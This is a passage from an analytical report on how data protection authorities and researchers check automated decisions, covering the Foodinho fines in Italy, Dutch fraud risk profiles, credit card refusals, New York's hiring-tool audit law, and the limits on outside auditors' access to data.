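In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million. Besides the missing safeguards, it found contradictory notices, no impact assessment for scoring or location tracking when the inspectors called, unlawful facial recognition, and the penalties for refusing orders, which Italian labour law forbids. It ordered Foodinho to:

- delete the facial recognition data within 30 days
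- give riders access to a human who can change a decision, and train staff to overrule the algorithm when necessary
- check regularly whether the algorithms' results are accurate
- prevent customers' ratings from having discriminatory effects
- stop the app from locating riders while it runs in the background

These orders are much more specific than the one Dun & Bradstreet received in Austria, and most had deadlines. However, they do not define a good accuracy check.

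According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*, Foodinho accepted the decision and said it would pay the reduced fine. Italian law lets a company settle by paying half the fine, in this case €2.5 million. Foodinho also obtained another 90 days to carry out the orders because they were technically complex.

The 2021 fine came to about €137 for each of the 19,000 riders. The 2024 fine came to the same amount for each of the 36,545 riders who had made a delivery in 2022, or €68 after the reduction. Authorities do not set fines per head, and they give more weight to the company's finances and the seriousness of the breaches. But the authority treated the earlier decision as an aggravating factor and complained that Foodinho had made no significant changes since, so one might have expected a relatively larger second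 fine. The court's annulment may partly explain Foodinho's inaction.

Foodinho also argued that the Spanish authority should have handled the case, since a Spanish company owns the platform. The Italian authority replied that Foodinho signed the riders' contracts and called itself the controller in its notices, and the Court of Cassation had taken the same view of the 2021 case. Italian jurisdiction helped the inspection, because the authority with the riders' complaints could examine the company itself, but it also means that the orders apply only in Italy. In EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, campaigners invite groups in other countries where Glovo operates to use the decision without repeating the investigation. That should work for the findings on the app's data flows, if the app is the same. Reusing the findings on scoring would be risky,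 since the weights differ even between Italian cities and the rating that had no real use in Italy may have one elsewhere.

Data protection law also covers only some of the issues that matter to riders. In February 2026 prosecutors put Foodinho under judicial supervision in an investigation into labour exploitation. Eurofound's *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute* reports that riders earned €2.50 per delivery on average.

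### Audits by agreement in the UK

In 2024 the UK's ICO took a gentler approach to AI recruitment tools, auditing companies that developed or supplied them, with the companies' agreement, and making recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with particular protected characteristics, and some inferred a person's gender or ethnicity from their name. The companies generally accepted the recommendations, and the ICO published a summary of its findings.

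The audits reached the companies that make the software, which a rejected applicant's complaint would rarely reach. A correction by one supplier can improve decisions at every employer that uses its product. But a company with something to hide can decline a voluntary audit, and Foodinho would have had little reason to hand over a file that contradicted its own statements. Voluntary audits are best suited to finding common mistakes across an industry, while an authority that suspects a particular company needs to inspect it.

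### Two Dutch risk profiles

The Netherlands has had two scandals over profiles that public bodies used to select people for fraud checks. In the first, the tax administration checked parents who received childcare benefits. The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the administration had unlawfully used applicants' nationality, including as an indicator in a system that selected applications for closer scrutiny. It fined the administration in 2021. Because the system recorded nationality, investigators could find the problem by establishing which data went into the selection and how staff used them.

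In the second case, a risk profile put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage, which was not visible in any data field and went unnoticed for over ten years. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used the profile to look for students who received more than they were entitled to. From 2012 to 2023 the profile gave higher risk scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived close to their parents. More than 350,000 students received a score. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

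Anyone could have understood the whole rule in a minute. Suppose that 6% of students with a Dutch background and 15% of students with a non-European background were in vocational education, under 20 and living near their parents. A rule that flagged this combination would select students in the second group two and a half times as often without using any information about origin. The case supports Edwards and Veale's objection to individual explanations, since even a complete and truthful explanation would not have revealed this disparity to a student.

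Detecting the effect therefore took statistics on many students. In 2023 the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit obtained totals on students' origins from the national statistics office and compared how often the profile classified each group as high risk. Such data are often unavailable because the GDPR restricts collecting information about ethnicity, so Holstege and colleagues tested whether they could have found the problem without it, using data on 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019.

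Their software starts with all the students in one group, splits them into two clusters of students with similar characteristics, then keeps splitting whichever cluster has the most varied outcomes. Finally, it compares the cluster that fared worst with everyone else. The cluster it flagged contained more vocational students, more who lived near their parents, and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. These groups matched those that the official statistics had shown to be at a disadvantage.

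An examiner who looks for the worst-treated cluster will always find one, even if a profile treats everyone alike. If the examiner tests ten clusters, each with an independent 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is about 40%. The researchers therefore formed the clusters with one part of the data, tested them on another, and used a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

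Several of the researchers work for Algorithm Audit, which has an interest in showing that its tool works. But the official statistics provided an independent check, and the software is free. The researchers acknowledge that their method can show that a profile treats groups differently, but that people have to judge whether the difference is unlawful. EU law can permit such a difference if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

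This kind of audit needs less cooperation than the inspection of Foodinho did, because an analyst with the input data and the results can do it at a desk without reading any code. But it could not have revealed the contradictions in Foodinho's notices or shown that the app tracked riders home. The chair of the Dutch authority has warned that discriminatory rules are "around every corner" in the country's executive agencies. If so, a quick statistical screening of many agencies would be a sensible way to choose which to inspect.

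### Refused credit cards and Uber's drivers

Data protection authorities have fined some controllers simply for failing to give a proper explanation. In Berlin, a bank's software rejected an online credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a high, regular income. When the customer asked why, the bank made general remarks about its scoring method and would not say what had counted against the application. The Berlin authority fined the bank in 2023, before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

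In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company in a similar case. Software had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit ratings. When the customers asked for the reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duty to give them.

Neither case required much technical capacity. The customer's letter and the company's reply were enough to show that the explanation was missing, and the burden was on the company to supply one. It would have been much harder to prove that a specific, plausible explanation was false. Unless authorities sometimes check the system, companies therefore have an incentive to give a confident but inaccurate answer, which carries less risk of a fine than an obviously empty one. At Foodinho, such checks took six days on site, and the decision came almost two years after the first visit.

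The Dutch authority fined Uber for broader failures of transparency. Uber had made the form for requesting data needlessly hard to find in its app, and gave drivers who asked for their data a copy that was difficult to interpret. Its privacy terms also failed to state how long it kept drivers' data or to which countries outside Europe it sent them. French drivers had complained through a human rights organisation, and the French authority passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. The Dutch authority did not rule on how Uber's software distributes work or pay, although drivers would need a readable copy of their data before they could question either.

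The duty to inform people is also the subject of the EDPB's coordinated action for 2026, which national authorities carry out in their own countries. The Board has usually published the combined results of such actions early in the following year. These should give a better indication of how common poor notices are than a handful of fines can. However, if authorities rely mainly on questionnaires, they will learn what companies say they do, which may differ from their practice. Foodinho's notice, for example, clearly but wrongly stated that it took no automated decisions.

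### How many cases end in a fine

The campaign group noyb has compared the authorities' case numbers with their fines and argues that only a tiny fraction of cases ends in a fine. It sees this as evidence that authorities are reluctant to enforce the law.

Authorities can reply that a fine is only one of their tools and often the wrong one. Many complaints concern an access request that a company has ignored, and the person gets the data once the authority intervenes. The Court of Justice partly supported this view in the Hessen savings bank case.

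The dispute over how often authorities issue fines is partly about which denominator to use. Ireland imposed four fines in 2025, equal to 0.03% of the 11,734 cases from individuals that it concluded, or 0.16% of the 2,569 formal complaints. It also reached ten inquiry decisions that year, so the share was 40% if all four fines came from these. The first figure includes simple queries, and the last leaves out nearly everyone who complained.

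A low rate across all cases is therefore weak evidence of leniency. The decision against Foodinho, which affected more than 36,000 people, counts as one fine, as does a fine on a municipality for copying seven identity documents. The most useful rate would be the share of serious breaches found that led to a fine or a binding order, but it cannot be calculated from the totals. noyb's point about delay is stronger, because a sanction that arrives after several years does little to discourage others.

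### Cases without a published decision

Most sanctions never come to public attention. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, an online database, ranked Foodinho's 2021 fine 114th among 3,059 fines, 543 of them Italian. Yet the EDPB counted 2,161 fines in 2025 alone, so the database must be missing many of those imposed since 2018. Italy's large share, about 18%, may reflect how regularly its authority publishes decisions as much as how strict it is. Such a database overrepresents large fines and underrepresents fines from countries that publish little.

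An authority can also remove a decision after publishing it. In March 2026 a court in Rome upheld an appeal against another decision that the Italian authority had taken in November 2024, and the authority removed the text from its website. The notice in its place, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), gives the decision's number and date but not the company's name, and describes the removal as temporary. Removing a decision that a court has rejected is fair to the company, but readers can no longer see how the authority investigated or what the court disagreed with.

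When a company settles, the public learns the authority's side but not a court's view. Because Foodinho accepted the 2024 decision, no court will rule on the authority's criticism of the expert report or on how much human involvement is enough. Complaints that end in a private agreement, and investigations that an authority drops, usually appear only as a number in an annual report. If the Berlin bank had sent its customer a proper explanation after the authority's first letter, there might have been no fine and no announcement, and other banks would not have learned from the case.

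Cases that authorities never open are the hardest to count, and the researchers' warning about the Glovo app in 2022 nearly went without one. If they had given up after the authority's refusal, the decision against Foodinho might have covered only the message to the dead rider and the excellence score, and the app could have kept reporting riders' locations on their days off.

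## Researchers' tests of notices, access requests and explanations

Outside researchers can send access requests for their own data or search employers' websites for legally required notices. Because they cannot demand internal records, they can see what an organisation sends or publishes but usually cannot tell whether it is true.

### Access requests in practice

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes how Dexe and colleagues asked seven Swedish home insurers, which together held 90–95% of the market, for "meaningful information". Three gave no information about even the basic workings of the insurance, and another three answered unduly late without a legitimate reason.

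The seven insurers make up nearly the whole Swedish market, so a larger sample would not have changed the result much. The study is weaker evidence of how each company usually behaves, since another employee might have written a better or worse reply.

It also does not show how many of the insurers broke the law. According to the review, the requests relied on the general right of access, and the premiums may not have been automated decisions. If they were not, the insurers may not have had to explain the logic behind them. A customer cannot tell whether a premium was an automated decision, because only the insurer knows how much its staff influenced the price.

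People who send requests often have to be persistent. In another study that the review covers, 56% of cases needed a reminder before the organisation gave a non-automated answer, and 13% needed more than four. Most customers probably would not send a fifth reminder, as a researcher will to get their data, so studies of this kind may overstate how often ordinary people get an answer.

Larger studies have examined access to personal data in general. *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020) covered about 341 controllers, nearly all of them leading websites in their category. The researchers could not obtain their data from 36% of the sites. Of the controllers that dealt with the request, 89% met the deadline, taking 16 days on average. Many sent structured files that were hard to interpret and came with no guide.

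Almost half of the controllers that handled a request identified the requester or sent the data in ways that could have compromised users' privacy. An authority that presses companies for quick and full replies should therefore also check that they verify who is asking. An explanation of a credit score, for example, would reveal someone's income and missed payments to an impostor.

*Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compares how major online services replied to access requests in 2018 and 2023. It finds the process satisfactory for nearly all of them, although the amount of data varied greatly. Amazon and Apple had not provided all the data in their earlier replies. The researchers could not match the replies with the services' privacy policies because the information was too vague. An ordinary user checking whether a company follows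 its privacy policy would have the same problem.

### What authorities know about the replies

For *The right of access in automated decision-making* (2022), Custers and Heijne asked the data protection authorities of 30 European countries what controllers send, and should send, when someone asks about an automated decision. Authorities in 21 countries replied between December 2020 and July 2021. Custers and Heijne also interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, but did not send any access requests themselves.

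| Information | Authorities that said controllers provide it | Authorities that considered it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected from the person | 12 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| Data obtained from elsewhere | 7 of 11 | 13 of 16 |
| Data inferred from other data | 8 of 12 | 13 of 16 |
| The category or profile the controller put the person in | 7 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| How the algorithm works or its rationale | 3 of 10 | 11 of 16 |
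| The code | 0 of 10 | 1 of 16 |

The biggest gap is in explaining how the algorithm works. Only three authorities said that controllers do this in practice, although the GDPR requires it. Controllers also said little about the consequences of a decision. Only one of eight authorities said that controllers listed advantages and disadvantages, and only two said that controllers indicated how significant the consequences were.

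These are authorities' impressions, and authorities mostly see the replies that people complain about, so controllers may do better than the table suggests. The answers date from before the rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, and practice may have changed since. The survey is more reliable on what the authorities knew. Nine of the 21 did not answer the question about current practice, and others answered only part of it, because they had no information or nothing conclusive. Five of the 16 that answered the other question did not consider an account of how the algorithm works essential, which would make it hard for them to enforce a duty to give one.

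Complaints had given the authorities little information about automated decisions. About half of the authorities kept statistics on complaints about access, and only two of these mentioned a complaint about automated decisions. Malta's dated from before the GDPR. In Spain, a man complained after a CaixaBank company refused him a credit card in 2020. The Spanish authority agreed that the company had not told him that an automated system had made the decision, or explained its logic, and ordered it to give a full answer. The small number of complaints does not show that almost everyone was satisfied, because people who do not know that software made a decision have no reason to ask about it or complain.

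Ten authorities said controllers invoke trade secrets or other intellectual property rights when people complain about access. The survey had no question about how often this happens. France's authority said companies sometimes mention trade secrets without explaining how an answer would reveal them. It holds that they must give reasons.

An authority could get better evidence than either the researchers or the survey. It can order a bank to hand over all the requests about automated decisions the bank received last year, with its replies, and can then grade a random sample. If 30 of 100 replies explained the logic, the true share for that bank would probably be between 21% and 39%. The sample would include people who gave up without complaining, and a lawyer could grade most of it in a few days.

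### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain software to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. On its public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the agency gives July 2023 as the start of enforcement and invites people to report employers that have not complied.

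The main measure is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

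*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search for what job seekers could find in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had published an audit and 12 (4%) a notice.

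The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often ran out of time. They had trained for the task, so a real applicant with 20 jobs to apply for would be less likely to find anything. But the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers also emailed the employers, which produced two more audits.

#### Why nobody can count the breaches

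An employer that has not published an audit may be breaking the law, or may not use any software the law covers. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance". They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit, including that the employer has decided the law does not cover its software, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit but prefers not to publish it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

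Software falls under the law if the employer relies only on its score, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same program to score CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each, so it does not. Applicants' chances may be almost the same at both, and nobody outside the companies can see the weights.

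The GDPR has the same weakness, since Foodinho could tell its riders that it took no automated decisions. But a European authority can demand evidence for such a claim. It could ask all the large lenders or employers in its country for this evidence at once, and would then know how many automated decisions there are to explain.

Some employers may have had good reason not to publish their audits. The fine for ignoring the law is up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation, but a published impact ratio below 0.8 might help an applicant sue for much more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios the Cornell team found were below 0.8, even though auditors said that many tools on the market would score below that. The published audits are probably a favourable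 selection, although the researchers could not prove it.

#### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had published an audit, while an industry report found that over 98% used software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law, so the gap does not show how many companies broke it. Some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the only public record of any change.

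Gerchick and colleagues also found problems in the audits, including missing information about applicants' race or sex. In a hypothetical case, an employer knows the sex of 800 applicants, and its software advanced 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. The software also advanced 60 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If 100 of these were men, of whom 50 advanced, and 100 were women, of whom 10 advanced, the overall rates would be 50% for men and 35.6% for women, and the ratio only 0.71. An auditor with the incomplete data could not rule this out.

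Combining results in an audit can also hide differences. The rules let employers pool their data with other users of the same product, as long as they contribute some of their own. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role. The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

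| Job | Group X advanced | Group Y advanced | Y's rate divided by X's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Office | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.11 |

Group Y does worse in each job but better overall, because most of its members applied for the job that is easier to get. An audit that reported only the last row would make the software appear to slightly favour Group Y. To detect this, an examiner needs the results for each job, which an employer has no duty to publish.

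*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the rules, which leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers also lease their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can access the vendor's code or training data.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff called the city's general hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,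 NYC Promises Improvements*. Few people complained about hiring software, and the agency had not looked into why.

The agency checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, such as with the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and the data. The agency had not used its own workbook for such investigations or asked the city's technology office for help. A count of its staff would not have shown that it had this technical capacity available and left it unused.

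The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which employs some of the researchers behind *Auditing the Audits*. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the agency examined only employers that had at least tried to comply and could not have found any that had ignored the law.

Sources disagree on how far the agency could have gone on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no proactive investigatory powers, whereas the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement allowed but rare. These accounts may refer to different powers. Local Law 144 may add none, but the agency has general ones, including the commissioner's power to issue subpoenas, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes.

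The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including staff training, consulting the technology office, and asking employers to demonstrate their software. It refused to study why complaints were rare or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches. Without such a process, it would have little evidence of widespread breaches even if there were many, which weakens its defence.

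Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, has run the agency since early 2026. It now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to make a list of their hiring software, but it sells this kind of advice, so it has some interest in making enforcement sound imminent.

Data protection authorities could copy the Comptroller's cheapest method and place test complaints with their own offices. A dozen calls about a refused loan would show whether staff recognise an automated decision or file the case as an ordinary bank dispute. Authorities could also review organisations that have published nothing.

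New York's experience also supports a central register, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend for audits. Dutch government bodies list algorithms in a public register, and UK government bodies publish transparency records about theirs. Registers spare people the search through 17 pages and can preserve old versions. But it is hard to judge a register's coverage from the number of entries without knowing how many algorithms are in use. A register with 900 entries covers 90% of systems if there are 1,000, but only 4.5% if there are 20,000. Authorities can estimate what is missing by comparing a register with what they find in inspections. If an authority inspects ten public bodies and finds 40 systems, only 12 of which are in the register, it could estimate that about 70% of systems are missing.

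### Whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision

The law is based on the assumption that a person who receives a proper explanation can use it to contest the decision. According to CIPL (2024), a policy centre, an adviser to the Court of Justice made a similar argument in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The court's reasoning was also similar.

The New York studies give some reason to doubt this, at least for published information. None of the 13 different audit reports that the Cornell team collected explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Only three notices mentioned the types of data the software used. *Null Compliance* also reviews earlier research, which found that disclosure helps some people in some circumstances and can backfire. Statements about equal opportunity, for example, can reduce applications from minority job seekers. A person would need hundreds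 of hours a year to read every privacy notice they encounter.

The evidence on notices to everyone applies only in part to answers given to individual rejected applicants. A rejected applicant has a strong reason to read the answer and a right to have a person review the decision. In New York, by contrast, an employer does not have to offer another way of being assessed unless another law requires it, so the main choice for someone who distrusts the software is not to apply.

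Researchers can also ask specialists. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts require of explanations under the GDPR by having them respond to sample explanations in a questionnaire. Experts can judge whether an explanation contains what the law requires, but they are poor substitutes for a rejected applicant because they know which questions to ask and have nothing at stake.

An experiment could test the assumption directly. Researchers would show volunteers a series of loan refusals based on the scoring rule described earlier, each with a file of payments and receipts. Some refusals would rest on a mistake, such as a payment recorded as missed that the receipts show was made on time. One group of volunteers would get only the refusal, another a list of the data used, and a third a counterfactual explanation. The researchers would then record whether the volunteers can predict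 what would change the result, whether they trust the right decisions, and whether they challenge the wrong ones.

An explanation can improve people's overall accuracy while making them worse at spotting mistaken decisions. In a hypothetical test, volunteers judge 100 refusals, of which 80 are correct and 20 are mistaken. Without an explanation, they accept 70% of each kind, so they judge 56 of the correct refusals and 6 of the mistaken ones rightly, or 62 in all. With a fluent explanation, they accept 90% of each kind and judge 72 + 2 = 74 rightly, but they catch only 2 of the 20 mistakes. A study that measured only overall accuracy, or asked people whether they felt informed, would report a success, even though the explanation made people worse at catching mistakes, which the law intends it to help them do.

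The experiment would also need about 680 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of people who challenge a wrong decision (at the usual 5% significance level). An authority could learn very little from a study that had 50 volunteers in each group and found no effect.

Even a successful experiment would leave doubt about how real applicants behave, because volunteers know that some decisions are wrong. A real applicant may assume that the bank is right, or may need the money this week and apply elsewhere. An authority could come closest to a real test by asking a large lender to send two versions of its explanation at random and counting the challenges and corrections that follow. A lender might agree, since it would learn how to avoid disputes, but it would have an interest in the version that produces fewer complaints. The authority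 would therefore have to check a sample of the unchallenged refusals for mistakes.

### Why outside auditors struggle to get data

Researchers who want to know whether a system treats groups differently need its results for many people, but they rarely get them. Organisations decide what to share and can dispute the researchers' findings afterwards. When the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that software used in US courts to predict reoffending was biased, the company behind it and some academics disputed the analysis. AlgorithmWatch stopped an investigation of Instagram under pressure from Meta. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) give both examples in *Access Denied* and argue that better access would have avoided much of the dispute over methods.

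They also simulated audits in which the auditor had limited data, and tried to estimate how differently two models treated groups of people. One model predicts reoffending and the other predicts healthcare coverage. The auditor had either totals only, individual records with the model's results, or individual records without them. Estimating these differences is one of the simplest tasks in auditing, but removing details from the individual records, or otherwise anonymising them, could greatly increase the errors.

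Sample size alone can determine whether an auditor can detect a gap between two groups. If a welfare office approves 50% of one group and 40% of another, an auditor with records on 100 people from each can say only that the gap is between about −4 and 24 percentage points, so it might not exist. With 2,000 from each, the range is about 7 to 13 points.

Anonymisation can then hide any disparity that remains. Suppose the office approves 50% of the majority, 52% of a minority of 300 people and 30% of another minority of 100. To protect individuals' identities, it merges the two minorities into "other". Their combined rate is 46.5%, or 93% of the majority's, so the auditor sees nothing unusual, even though the smaller minority's rate is only 60% of the majority's.

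Authorities' two jobs therefore conflict. An authority that insists on strong anonymisation protects the people in the file but makes it harder for anyone else to find out whether the system treats them fairly. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation could exploit this by handing over poor data and taking credit for its openness.

Some privacy tools, such as differential privacy, do less damage. If the office adds a little random noise to the totals it publishes, a count that is off by two changes the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points for a group of 2,000 and by 10 points for a group of 20. Noise therefore works well for large groups, but an auditor needs larger samples for small groups, which are often the most at risk.

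The authority can avoid the conflict because it can demand the full records and its staff are bound to secrecy, so nobody has to anonymise the file first. The staff can compare groups of any size, job by job or office by office, and publish only the results. If the organisation does not record ethnicity, the authority could ask the national statistics office for totals, as Algorithm Audit did in the Dutch student grant case.

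Zaccour and colleagues think that data protection authorities may lack the resources for such audits, and that they typically choose other kinds of investigation. Outside researchers could help by writing and publishing the code for an audit, which the authority could run on the real records before releasing the totals. The researchers would not need to see anyone's file, and the organisation could check the method in advance. The authority would still need an analyst to check that the organisation has sent all the records, since leaving out withdrawn or unfinished applications could make an unfair system look fair.
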